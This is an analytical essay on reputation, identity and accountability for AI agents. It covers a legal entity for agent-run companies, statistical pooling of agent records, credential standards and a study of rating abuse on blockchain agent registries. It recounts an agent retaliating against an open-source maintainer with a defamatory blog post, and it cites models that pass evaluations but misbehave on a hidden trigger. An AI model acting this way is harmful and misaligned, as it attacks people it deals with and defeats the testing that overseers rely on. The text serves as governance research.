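In February 2026, an agent whose operator was hidden used the name "MJ Rathbun" to submit a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him for prejudice. Willison (2026), a software developer, recorded the reply on 12 February.

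At that point, outsiders could see a GitHub account, a blog and signs that the agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Nobody had claimed the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh asked readers to plot what times of day the account was active, hoping to learn how it operated. The account remained active in the meantime.

He considered two explanations. The operator might have told the agent to write the attack, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the behaviour might have come from the agent's "soul" document, a file describing its personality that both the operator and the agent can edit. OpenClaw's default version tells the agent to "have opinions" and be resourceful, and adds, "This file is yours to evolve." If the file was the cause, part of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the default text, a fourth party besides the user,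 the operator and the model's developer.

Shambaugh thought it made little difference whether the operator ordered the attack or left the agent unsupervised, because either way one person could now harass thousands of people without anyone tracing it. But it would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to trust the same operator's next agent, because an operator who ordered the attack is dangerous with any software, while one who left an agent unsupervised might learn from the experience.

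The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he described the agent as a "social experiment" to test whether it could contribute to open-source projects. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and he rotated between models from several providers. The Decoder also reported that he apologised and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication.

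All of this comes from his own account. He gave no name, so nobody can attach the episode to his record, and he could start another agent tomorrow with a clean record. A record of the model wouldn't have helped much either, since several models shared the work.

### A company for agents to act through

Arbel and colleagues want the law to link every agent to an owner before anything goes wrong. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an agent's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as an entity with stable goals. To provide both, they propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new legal entity owned by humans and run by AI agents. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

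The owner registers the A-corp, discloses who they are, and gives a digital key to an AI manager. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as authority to make purchases of up to 100 dollars. Customers check these credentials against a public registry. Anything an agent does with valid credentials counts as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp can't escape responsibility by arguing that the agent exceeded its authority. After a fraud, investigators can trace the permissions back through the manager's key to the human owner.

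Under this system, Rathbun's operator would have had to register before his agent could act in public. Shambaugh wouldn't necessarily have known the operator's name, because the registry could withhold an owner's identity from people the agent deals with unless investigators required disclosure. Arbel and colleagues compare this with a card payment, where the shop knows that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is. A reputation system could likewise show customers the combined record of an owner's A-corps without naming the owner. That would answer much of the privacy objection, though a small operator would still start without a record.

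Attaching reputation to the operator depends largely on disclosure of owners. In May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents, which would be liable with their own assets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), by the same three scholars, objects that the bill has no registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so its liability rule "cannot find its defendant".

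Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which means owners normally lose no more than they invested. If an A-corp with 5,000 dollars steals 50,000 and its owner moves the money out, its customers may recover very little. Courts can hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or serves to hide a fraud, but suing is slow and expensive, so nobody will do it over a bad 20-dollar job. Reputation could address these small losses if the record follows the owner from one A-corp to the next.

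Someone might try to create a new A-corp for every fraud. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital requirements to discourage this, and point out that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has a valuable name to protect, so chameleon trucking firms are a better guide to what an operator with a bad name would do.

Arbel and colleagues' argument for thick identity is more speculative. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so they expect an A-corp's AI manager to avoid lawsuits and share control only with agents whose goals match its own. A-corps that choose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like coherent agents that respond to penalties. This requires managers with fairly stable goals. In experiments by Han and colleagues, changing one word of the prompt moved some models most of the way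 between cooperating and defecting, which suggests that an owner could quickly change a manager's goals. Arbel and colleagues also acknowledge that an owner who disagrees with the manager might take out the assets and close the A-corp. As long as owners have that much power, an A-corp's record is mostly evidence about its owner.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan disputes the focus on legal personhood, which she argues is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but in each case the law worked through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An A-corp has a human owner but needs no human manager. If the owner is a passive investor who has never read the prompt, a record attached to that investor wouldn't predict much. It would be better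 to also register the person who decides how the agents are configured.

### Long chains and ownerless agents

Hu and colleagues object that holding the operator responsible works only in the simplest cases, like today's, where an identifiable firm runs an agent through a developer's service. As agents delegate to other agents, the human at the top becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for decisions they barely understood or controlled. Eventually there may be no human at all, as with agents created by other agents, agents that people have abandoned but left running, and agents that control their own cryptocurrency wallets and pay their own costs.

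Arbel and colleagues propose recording every delegation in a long chain, so that an investigator can see who authorised what. This makes it possible to find the operator, but blaming the operator could still be unfair, depending on how much control it retains. Suppose an operator's agent fails in 0.1 percent of jobs and passes parts of each job to nine outside agents, each of which independently fails 1 percent of the time. If any failure ruins the job, about 8.7 percent of jobs go wrong, nearly all because an outside agent failed. If the operator switches to outside agents that fail 0.2 percent of the time, the total falls to about 1.9 percent. So although the operator can't supervise each decision, blaming it for failures gives it a reason to choose reliable subcontractors.

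To do that, it needs reliable records of its subcontractors, which may have subcontractors of their own. Some failures also come from the way agents interact, and Reid and colleagues warn that no single organisation's controls can address these. In such cases, the operator at the top really is a crumple zone, blamed for a failure it had little control over. It might still be reasonable to make that operator compensate the customer, who had even less control, while recording the failure as shared.

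Arbel and colleagues propose compulsory registration for ownerless agents. Agents would need an A-corp to take significant actions, and businesses that failed to check for one could share the liability. An unregistered agent would then have trouble opening an account, enforcing a contract or buying computing power. They don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, because some customers, and certainly sellers of illegal goods, prefer not to know whom they are dealing with.

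A buyer can protect itself even without such a law. It can treat an agent with no identifiable operator as having no record, however many good ratings the agent's name has collected, and refuse to pay in advance. Someone who never chose to deal with the agent, such as the target of a defamatory blog post, can't protect themselves this way. Their best remaining option may be to find out which company's computers the agent runs on and ask that company to cut it off, which the company can do even if nobody owns the agent.

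## Should reputation attach to the model and prompt?

Even when an agent's operator is unknown, its behavior comes from its model, prompt and tools. If the purchasing agent in the opening example knew exactly which configuration it was dealing with, it could look up how that configuration had treated other customers, whoever was running it.

A tester can also run a thousand identical copies of a configuration overnight, which is impossible with a person. If 3,000 test orders produce no failure, the failure rate on orders of that kind is very probably below 0.1 percent. Results from real deals by different copies can be pooled in the same way. If a configuration ruins one order in 1,000, a single copy with 200 deals has only an 18 percent chance of having ruined any, while a shared record of 100,000 deals would contain about 100 ruined orders.

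Bulk tests have to run the whole agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers and researchers have little basis for inferring an agent's behaviour from questions put to the bare model, though it calls its evidence preliminary. Some agents might also behave well only in tests. Hu and colleagues cite research on models that passed evaluations and then misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared, even after safety training meant to remove the behaviour. Ratings from real customers are harder to game, but they too would miss a trigger that hadn't come up yet.

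### Copying a good configuration

Copying a well-rated configuration exactly also copies whatever made it reliable, whereas someone who steals a plumber's name gets her customers but not her skill. If the original configuration fills 99 percent of its orders correctly, the copy should do about as well on similar orders, so customers who trust its work aren't making a mistake.

Hu and colleagues describe a less innocent version, "fork laundering", in which someone clones a trusted agent, modifies the clone, and lets it benefit from its resemblance to the original. They cite research in which attackers reproduced a machine-learning model's behavior by querying its public interface. A replica made this way could behave like the original on ordinary orders but differently on rare ones, so resemblance is much weaker evidence than an exact match.

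An operator can run an exact copy of a configuration and still cheat its customers. The agent may clean a database perfectly while the operator sells the customer's data or refuses a refund, because the configuration doesn't control those decisions. A copier also has less reason to protect the configuration's record than the operator who built it. Suppose an operator spends 20,000 dollars on testing and introductory discounts to build the record, and a copier uses it the next day for nothing. If the copier's cheating ruins the record, both lose some future sales, but the first operator also loses its 20,000 dollars.

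Free copying also gives operators less reason to build a good record, since competitors who paid nothing for it can charge less. The first operator could keep its prompt secret, or charge for copies and require a stake from anyone who uses one. A buyer can reasonably use the configuration's record to predict the quality of the work, but needs other evidence of what the copier will do with the buyer's money.

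### How much one deployment reveals about another

Most agents that share a model have different prompts. Pooling means using the records of related agents, such as those on the same model, to predict how one of them will behave. How well it works depends on how much the agents differ.

Suppose agents on a model cooperate 80 percent of the time on average. A Beta($a$, $b$) distribution describes how the cooperation rate varies across deployments. Its average is $a/(a+b)$, and a larger $a+b$ means deployments cluster more tightly around that average. To estimate the rate for one deployment, a buyer only needs to add that deployment's observed cooperative acts to $a$ and its defections to $b$, then recalculate the average.

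If prompts matter little, the deployments' cooperation rates might follow Beta(8, 2), which has an average of 0.8. After one deployment defects five times in a row, its estimated cooperation rate falls to $8/(10+5)$, or 0.53. If prompts matter a lot, the rates might follow Beta(0.8, 0.2), which has the same average, but the same five defections lower the estimate to $0.8/(1+5)$, or 0.13.

| | Prompts matter little: Beta(8, 2) | Prompts matter a lot: Beta(0.8, 0.2) |
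|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 80% | 80% |
| Deployments that cooperate less than half the time | 2% | 17% |
| Estimate after five cooperative acts | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Estimate after five defections | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The model-wide record counts for as much as ten of the deployment's own deals in the first case and only one in the second. So it helps most when a deployment is new and its model behaves much the same under any prompt. When prompts change behavior a lot, the model's average is still the best guess before the first deal, but it is a risky basis for a large prepayment. After a few of the deployment's own deals, it is almost irrelevant.

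A buyer who doesn't know which case applies can use the defections as evidence. Five in a row would occur in about 0.3 percent of new deployments under Beta(8, 2) and 5.9 percent under Beta(0.8, 0.2). If the buyer initially thought the two cases equally likely, its estimate should fall to about 0.15. So when an agent behaves very differently from its model's average, the buyer should rely mostly on the agent's own record.

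A small change would let existing reputation software pool records across deployments of the same model. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, uses the standard Beta Reputation System, which starts every agent at Beta(1, 1), whatever model it runs on. Pooling would replace those two ones with numbers fitted to other deployments of the same model. The numbers would have to differ between models, since prompts affect some models much more than others.

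Research on other kinds of behaviour disagrees about how much the model matters. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) finds stable patterns attributable to the model in 345,667 recorded runs from 21 benchmarks, after controlling for the task and the surrounding software. But its method selects features that distinguish models and stay stable across tasks, which makes such patterns easier to find. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) finds that in 44 of 63 comparisons of software engineering agents, the orchestration framework explained more of the variation in behaviour than the model did.

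Changing that software can affect success as well as style. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer-service tasks with one kind of orchestration and 6 with another. Each task was run only once, but the same kind of orchestration was the worst for all three models tested. Overall, the evidence favours pooling agents that share both a model and orchestration software over pooling by model alone. None of these three papers measures honesty towards a counterparty, so they don't settle how large $a+b$ should be for honesty.

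### When an edited agent counts as the same

Operators edit their agents often, so if reputation attaches to a configuration, there must be a rule for which edits start a new record. Suppose every edit does. An operator finds that its agent garbles one foreign address in 200 and could fix this by adding a sentence to the prompt. But with a blank record, it would have to discount its next 100 orders, at 20 dollars each, by perhaps 15 percent, or 300 dollars in total. Unless the fault costs it more than that, the operator will leave it alone or save up its fixes for a yearly release. Buyers would also face a market full of apparent newcomers, many of them good agents that had just been improved. If ratings survive every edit instead, operators can profit by reconfiguring their agents without telling buyers.

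Hu and colleagues propose cryptographically linking an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. They acknowledge that this approach has a "granularity problem" and leave it open. There are at least three ways to approach this problem.

Exact matching compares digital fingerprints of the configuration's files. Changing a single comma produces a new fingerprint, so it is always clear whether two configurations match. But an operator could then get rid of a bad record by adding a comma, which is even easier than registering a new name. A market could prevent this by letting good ratings lapse after any change while keeping bad ones until new evidence outweighs them. An operator that has fixed a fault would then need some way to show it.

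One option is to re-test an agent after material changes. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a trust layer for networks of agents in which a change to the model behind an advertised service cancels the earlier evidence and requires a new validation. Attestations also expire, after which the system discounts or rechecks them, so an unreported change might still be discovered.

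An experiment by Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, suggests that such tests are worthwhile. They gave three open models the same persona, the same memories of resisting pressure, and the same workplace rules. Each model then had to choose whether to follow the rules in 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields, with each scenario run five times. Most scenarios included pressure to break the rules. Gemma 4 complied in 97.1 percent of runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 94.5 percent and GLM-5.3 Flash in 93.8 percent. Running the same model again changed its rate by less than 1 percentage point.

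A swap from Gemma to GLM would therefore more than double the violation rate, from 2.9 to 6.2 percent, an increase of 3.3 points with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.2. The 2.5-point gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is only just statistically significant, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. They found no significant difference between GLM and DeepSeek, though a gap of 3 points is still compatible with the data. When they asked the agents beforehand how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, every model professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so an interview would not have revealed the differences. Telling an agent that its model had changed and that it should hold to its established principles didn't help either.

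A re-test must be fairly large to detect differences like these. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 3 to 6 percent, a tester needs about 750 independent trials of each version. At the price per game that Han and colleagues paid for their prisoner's dilemmas, both sets would cost about 20 dollars, but realistic jobs would cost far more. Testers also can't easily tell which changes matter by reading them, since turning a paragraph into a list can drastically change an agent's behavior. A sensible policy might be to run a small test after every edit, and a large one if the small test shows a shift or the operator has changed the model. An outside tester should write new questions each time so that the operator can't tune its agent to them.

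Partial carry-over keeps a fraction of the old ratings. Suppose an operator edits an agent that has succeeded in 190 of 200 deals. The table shows the agent's estimated success rate after ten more deals, if starting over means going back to the model's Beta(8, 2) prior.

| Old record kept | All ten new deals succeed | Five of the ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 95% | 93% |
| A tenth | 97% | 80% |
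| None | 90% | 65% |

If operators keep a tenth of their record after an edit, an honest operator loses almost nothing when the edit is harmless, and buyers still notice quickly when it is harmful. However, buyers are exposed for the first few deals after a harmful edit, when the estimate is still 95 percent. A re-test could determine how much of the record to keep, which would be most of it if the new version behaves like the old one.

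Whichever rule a market uses, it should compare each new version with the one that earned the ratings, not just the previous one. Otherwise, an operator could make ten edits that each reduce reliability by 2 points, too little for most tests to detect, and the agent would be 20 points less reliable but still have its original ratings.

### Memory

An agent's memory changes with every deal. If reputation attaches to an exact configuration that includes memory, every agent becomes a newcomer after each deal, and no record can contain more than one rating. If the configuration excludes memory, an operator can add "never give refunds" to the agent's notes and keep its reputation, because the prompt hasn't changed.

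The effects of memory are hard to predict from its contents. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, adding the persona and memories raised compliance by 5.8 points in Gemma but made no significant difference in the other two models. They also cite work by Goyal and Ray on moving an agent's memories to a new model. Memories in a fixed format transferred reliably, but compressed notes in ordinary language raised or lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the move.

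A workable compromise might be to count the memory software and anything the operator writes into memory as part of the configuration, and to count notes from ordinary deals as experience. The market would periodically re-test the agent with its current memory loaded. Re-testing wouldn't catch a customer who plants a false memory between tests, and the compromise requires a reliable record of who wrote what into memory.

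*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend and improve themselves, keeps roughly this kind of history for each agent in a log that it only adds to. Rewinding an agent to an earlier turn adds an entry marking that point and deletes nothing. A new agent can branch off from any point, inheriting the original's persona and its transcript up to there. A reputation system could use such a log to establish that two agents shared their first 400 deals and then separated. It could apply the ratings from those deals to both agents and gradually reduce how much each one's later ratings count towards the other. But the log would contain customers' private business, so buyers would probably have to rely on an auditor to read it.

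### When one operator damages a model's reputation

Pooling operators' records means that misconduct by some can damage the reputations of honest ones. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group whose members have individual track records that outsiders see only imperfectly, so outsiders also judge each member by the group's past behavior. A buyer might judge operators that use the same model in the same way.

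Tirole's 1993 working paper of the same title sets out the model in detail. Some members of a group are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists cheat only when they gain from it. Suppose these types make up 40, 10 and 50 percent of an AI model's operators. Each period, a tenth of operators leave and new ones replace them, and a buyer has a 50 percent chance of discovering that an operator has cheated before. At any time, 10 percent of the operators who always cheat are new and have not cheated yet, and half of the rest go undetected, so 55 percent of them appear never to have cheated.

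If the opportunists behave honestly, an operator with a clean-looking record will be honest with probability $0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.55)$, or 94 percent. If they all cheat, the probability is $0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.55)$, or 55 percent. If buyers pay in advance only when they are at least two-thirds confident that the operator will be honest, they pay in the first case, and opportunists stay honest to keep that trust, provided it is worth enough to them. In the second case buyers refuse, so opportunists gain nothing from a clean record and keep cheating. The same operators and model can therefore have either a good collective reputation or a bad one.

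A temporary shock can permanently move a group from the good outcome to the bad one. Tirole supposes that cheating becomes so profitable for one period that everybody does it. Those members then have bad records and little reason to reform. Buyers can't tell how long a member has been active, so they suspect newcomers too. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers do better by cheating from the start, and the group's bad reputation persists after everyone who caused it has left. Tirole calls this the "original sin" of the elders. A one-period crackdown may not undo it, although the published article derives conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) finds similar persistence when conditions change at random. A group with a good reputation can keep it as conditions worsen, and a group with a bad reputation may not recover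 when conditions improve. Fast turnover shortens the period of suspicion in Tirole's model, so an AI model's reputation might recover sooner than a profession's.

Tirole also considers a firm whose customers see only its average quality. A car buyer doesn't know who assembled the car, but the manufacturer may know and can fire careless workers to protect the brand. A developer is in a similar position when buyers recognise its model but know little about the operators. It can see which accounts attract complaints, and if it hosts the model, it may also be able to inspect their prompts and cut them off. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents, most of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the developers of a few models could police a large share of the market.

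Developers would mainly want to police misconduct that customers trace back to their models. An operator who cheats while concealing which model it uses doesn't harm that model's reputation, so disclosing the model would give its developer more reason to act. The developer could also train the model to refuse instructions to deceive customers. The model's deployments would then be more alike, closer to Beta(8, 2) than to Beta(0.8, 0.2), so its record would be more useful to buyers.

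But expulsion is a weaker threat to operators than dismissal is to Tirole's workers. He assumes that a fired worker doesn't find a job at another such firm, while a banned operator can switch to a rival's model the same day. If the developer has released the model's weights, the operator can keep running it on its own computers. A developer can also escape a bad collective record by retiring the model and releasing a similar one under a new name. Tirole describes an equivalent for firms, which may be able to recover only through mass dismissals that include honest workers. Honest operators would likewise lose their share of the old model's record.

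### Separate records for each kind of work

Even an unchanged configuration can be good at one job and bad at another. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Several proposals from 2026 therefore divide the record by task. *TrustFlow*, for example, replaces an agent's single score with separate scores for different topics.

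*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, which also records how rigorously the results were checked. In one example, an agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92 percent success, as measured by automated tests. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers put its success rate on the audits at 85 percent. A client wants an audit of software that handles 10 million dollars. A single overall score would favour the first agent, but the system ignores its debugging card and picks the second. If the first agent had ten audits that only automated scanners had checked, the system could still reject it or require a larger stake.

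Chishti and colleagues present this design without experiments and leave open how to measure the strength of a check. Dividing a record also leaves less evidence in each part. With 30 audits and 85 percent success, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be between about 68 and 94 percent.

One response is to pool evidence again, this time across one agent's related tasks instead of across agents. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, estimate an agent's skill at a task from a weighted average of its results on that task and on related ones. In their simulations, this helps when agents differ a lot, direct evidence is scarce and the skills are correlated. With one observation per skill, giving related results a small weight reduced the average shortfall relative to the best available agent from 0.176 to 0.107, on a scale where perfect performance is 1.

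They then examined published results from 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for phone calls, payments, music and other purposes. Sending each task to the best agent for its app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best agent overall, a gain of 0.041. However, Xia and Wang picked the best agent for each app and scored it on the same tasks, so luck alone would produce some gain. The gain was between 0.059 and 0.089 in subsets with about ten tasks per app, but only 0.010 in a separate set with nearly 50 per app. They attribute this pattern mainly to how closely the skills were correlated, but luck would produce it too. A fairer test would choose the agents using half of the tasks and score them on the other half.

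Borrowing also creates an opening for fraud. Xia and Wang simulated an agent with a perfect record in an easy skill and no record in the skill a customer needed. Their system sent it the customer's tasks, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94. Giving borrowed evidence less weight didn't help, because an agent with no direct evidence is scored entirely on borrowed evidence, however small the weight. The ratings weren't faked, since the agent really did do the easy work.

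Only one of the four defences tested stopped the attack. It disallowed borrowing for any agent that had never attempted the target skill. An attacker could get around this by attempting the skill once and failing, but it then needed 64 successes in the easy skill to win the work. After two or more failures, 64 successes weren't enough.

Starting from an average, as in the Beta example, might be another defence, though Xia and Wang didn't test it. Suppose agents succeed in 80 percent of phone tasks on average, and this average is given the weight of ten deals. If a note-taking success counts as a tenth of a phone success, one such success raises an untested agent's estimate from 80 percent to only 80.2 percent. The agent would need more than 300 of them to overtake an honest rival with an estimate of 95 percent. It might achieve that in a few hours, so the system should also limit the total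 weight of borrowed evidence. A limit of five deals would keep the estimate below 87 percent until the agent had a real record in phone tasks.

AppWorld measures competence, and competence is a good reason to keep separate records. But an agent that commits fraud, such as stealing a customer's password while debugging, gives every future customer a reason to avoid it, including those who want a security audit.

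## How can a counterparty verify who and what it is dealing with?

A good record helps a buyer only if it belongs to the agent the buyer is dealing with. Credentials can help establish this, but different credentials prove different things. Suppose a purchasing agent is about to pay $50,000 in advance to a seller called DataTidy, which has 500 good ratings. The purchasing agent could check that DataTidy holds the same cryptographic key as the seller that earned the ratings, that a named company takes responsibility for DataTidy, or that DataTidy is running a stated configuration.

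The key is the easiest thing to check. The purchasing agent sends a random number, DataTidy signs it with a private key, and the purchasing agent tests the signature against the public key listed beside the ratings. This stops an impostor who has copied only the name. But the signature would still be valid if the operator had switched models, sold the key, or had a copy of it stolen.

To prove ownership, DataTidy could present a certificate in which a company registry confirms that DataTidy Ltd controls the key. The buyer would then know whom to sue, but not whether the company could pay damages or which model it is running.

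To prove its configuration, DataTidy would need an attestation, which is technical proof that a particular piece of software is running. The attestation would reveal Monday's switch, but a dishonest operator running a copy of a good configuration would pass the same check.

A cautious buyer would want all of these proofs, and they would have to be tied together. Otherwise DataTidy could sign with its own key but forward questions about its configuration to an honest seller's machine and pass on the answers.

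### Identifiers, delegation tokens and Agent Cards

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session. The ID contains a unique identifier and a set of attributes, such as safety documentation, certifications or past incidents. In their most detailed version, the identifier has one part for the system and another for the session. If the underlying model changes, the system part should change too. A fine-tuned (further trained) version gets a new system identifier with a link to the original. The system prompt is only an optional attribute, so rewriting it would not change the system identifier.

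A buyer can rely on such an ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its claimed author and belongs to the session in question. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can ensure most of this. The buyer must also trust the author, and even a trustworthy author can get things wrong. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the GPT-4 system card, so an ID linking to that card would have been authentic but out of date.

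One session is also too short to build a reputation, so the proposal links related sessions and keeps incident records for a whole system or user as well as for single sessions. But a user could break the link between two sessions by pasting the old conversation into a new one.

A later proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), links an agent to the person who gave it its job. It builds on OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The user first logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token identifying the user. The user then registers the agent, which gets its own token with an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits. Finally, the user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, states what the agent may do and gives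 an expiry date. DataTidy could use these tokens to confirm that a real customer had authorised the purchasing agent to spend 50,000 dollars, and DataTidy's owner could issue similar tokens for its own agent.

This chain connects a person to a description of an agent, but it doesn't show that the description matches the software. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same protocol, includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token names the model as GPT-4, gives a version and a provider, and is valid for 24 hours. If the operator replaced the model a minute after receiving the token, it would remain valid for the rest of the 24 hours. The sample also has a field for attestation evidence, which could connect the description to the software if the operator had such evidence.

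Delegation gets harder to verify when agents pass work to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, explains that OAuth 2.0, the authorisation protocol beneath OpenID Connect, assumes that a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Agents often act long after anyone consented, and they call many services in a single task. Without changes to the protocol, developers have to either give the agent a key with very broad powers or let it reuse its owner's token, in which case a service can't tell the agent's actions from its owner's. The review found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable chain of delegation. If DataTidy hands parts of a job to nine subcontractors, it therefore has no standard way to prove to the buyer who authorised each of them.

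Even a single company's system can lack identity checks. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, observe that when a program responds at an agent's step in the workflow, current frameworks accept it as that agent.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) deals mainly with how agents find and talk to one another. An operator writes and publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's name, web address, skills and login requirements. Other agents read the card to decide whether to make contact. A signature can prove who wrote the card, and its web address links it to the owner of a domain, but neither proves that the agent has the listed skills. The operator can also change the agent's model or prompt without updating the card.

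Official standards lag behind these proposals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) reports that the initiative identifies agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities. The initiative is a plan to write standards, so it gives a buyer nothing to check. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, had a draft on agent identity, but it was still at an early stage when *AI Identity* appeared in April 2026.

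### Three registries on a blockchain

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an Ethereum scheme, would add a trust layer to A2A through separate public blockchain registries for identity, reputation and validation. Its official page still lists it as a draft, but people have already built and used the identity and reputation registries.

An operator registers an agent by creating a numbered digital token, held in the operator's crypto wallet. The token points to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and how to contact it. Anyone except the token's owner and authorised operators can post a numerical rating for the agent and label what the rating measures. Independent checkers would record in the validation registry whether the agent's work passed a test. A checker might repeat the work with its own money at stake, or examine a hardware attestation or a cryptographic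 proof.

The ratings stay with the token whatever the owner changes behind it, and they go with the token if the owner sells it. The blockchain records the sale and clears the agent's payment address, so customers can at least see that the name has changed hands, which they couldn't in most of the models of trade in names discussed earlier. It doesn't record a change of language model in this way. In the *ERC-8004* online discussion, a developer objected that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 includes the language model in an agent's signature, and called this a big gap.

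| Design | What it ties together | After a change of model | After a change of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance IDs | A session, a system and information about both | The system identifier should change | The system identifier stays |
| Delegation tokens | A user, a description of an agent and its permissions | The tokens stay valid until they expire or the user revokes them | The same |
| Agent Cards | A web address and the operator's own description | The card stays unless the operator edits it | The same |
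| ERC-8004 identity and reputation registries | A token, its current owner and its ratings | The token and ratings stay | The same |

ERC-8004's validation registry could in principle let a counterparty verify an agent's model through an attestation. But the registry had no confirmed deployment on the main networks by mid-May 2026, when the first large study of the standard ended.

### What people put in the registries

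For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains. The data run from the registries' launch on each chain, in late January or early February 2026, to 13 May. They also fetched the files that the entries pointed to and collected data on related payments. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

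| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Never pointed to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Have a valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment and no link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as linked to one another | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
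| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three chains, only about 7 percent of registered agents had a valid file listing a service that someone could contact. About a quarter had no file. On BSC, most had a valid file that listed no services. Xiong and colleagues conclude that most registrations are placeholders. The repetition in the descriptions supports this, since 77 percent of the agents with a usable description shared just 50 texts.

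On Ethereum, 1 percent of wallets held 58.5 percent of the agents. The agents in one wallet aren't always run by the same person, since some platforms register agents on behalf of their users. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses.

The ratings have no common scale. Some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100, even under the same label, and a few hundred entries on Base record an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry provides a function that averages whichever ratings the caller selects, and the size of a rating is practically unlimited. To move the average of $n$ ratings from $m$ to a target $\tau$, an attacker therefore needs only one more rating, with the value

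$$(n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. At the median fee, posting a rating costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would provide only limited protection, because most agents have so few ratings. Among agents with scores on a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one extra perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

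The specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and relies on callers to choose reviewers they trust. It leaves judging reviewers to outside services, which had yet to emerge.

To find linked reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet. They flagged several reviewers as a likely Sybil group if their funding led back to the same wallet. Shared funding doesn't prove shared control, because an exchange or a platform might supply the first funds for many unrelated users. But the reviewers' conduct also suggests shared control. The largest groups worked through long lists of agents, using the same scores and labels repeatedly, and on Base one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

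The linked reviewers' motives are less clear. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC. The reviewers also had little to gain, since the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in identifiable payments. Much of this activity may be automated posting to fill an empty registry, which is weak evidence of how a busy market would look. But if people post this many dubious ratings when little money is involved, they would probably post more if the ratings helped sell $50,000 orders.

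The study's six recommendations would make the registries much harder to abuse:

- The standard should define one test for whether a registered agent is live, and software should hide agents that fail it.
- A public list should fix the unit, range and direction of each type of rating.
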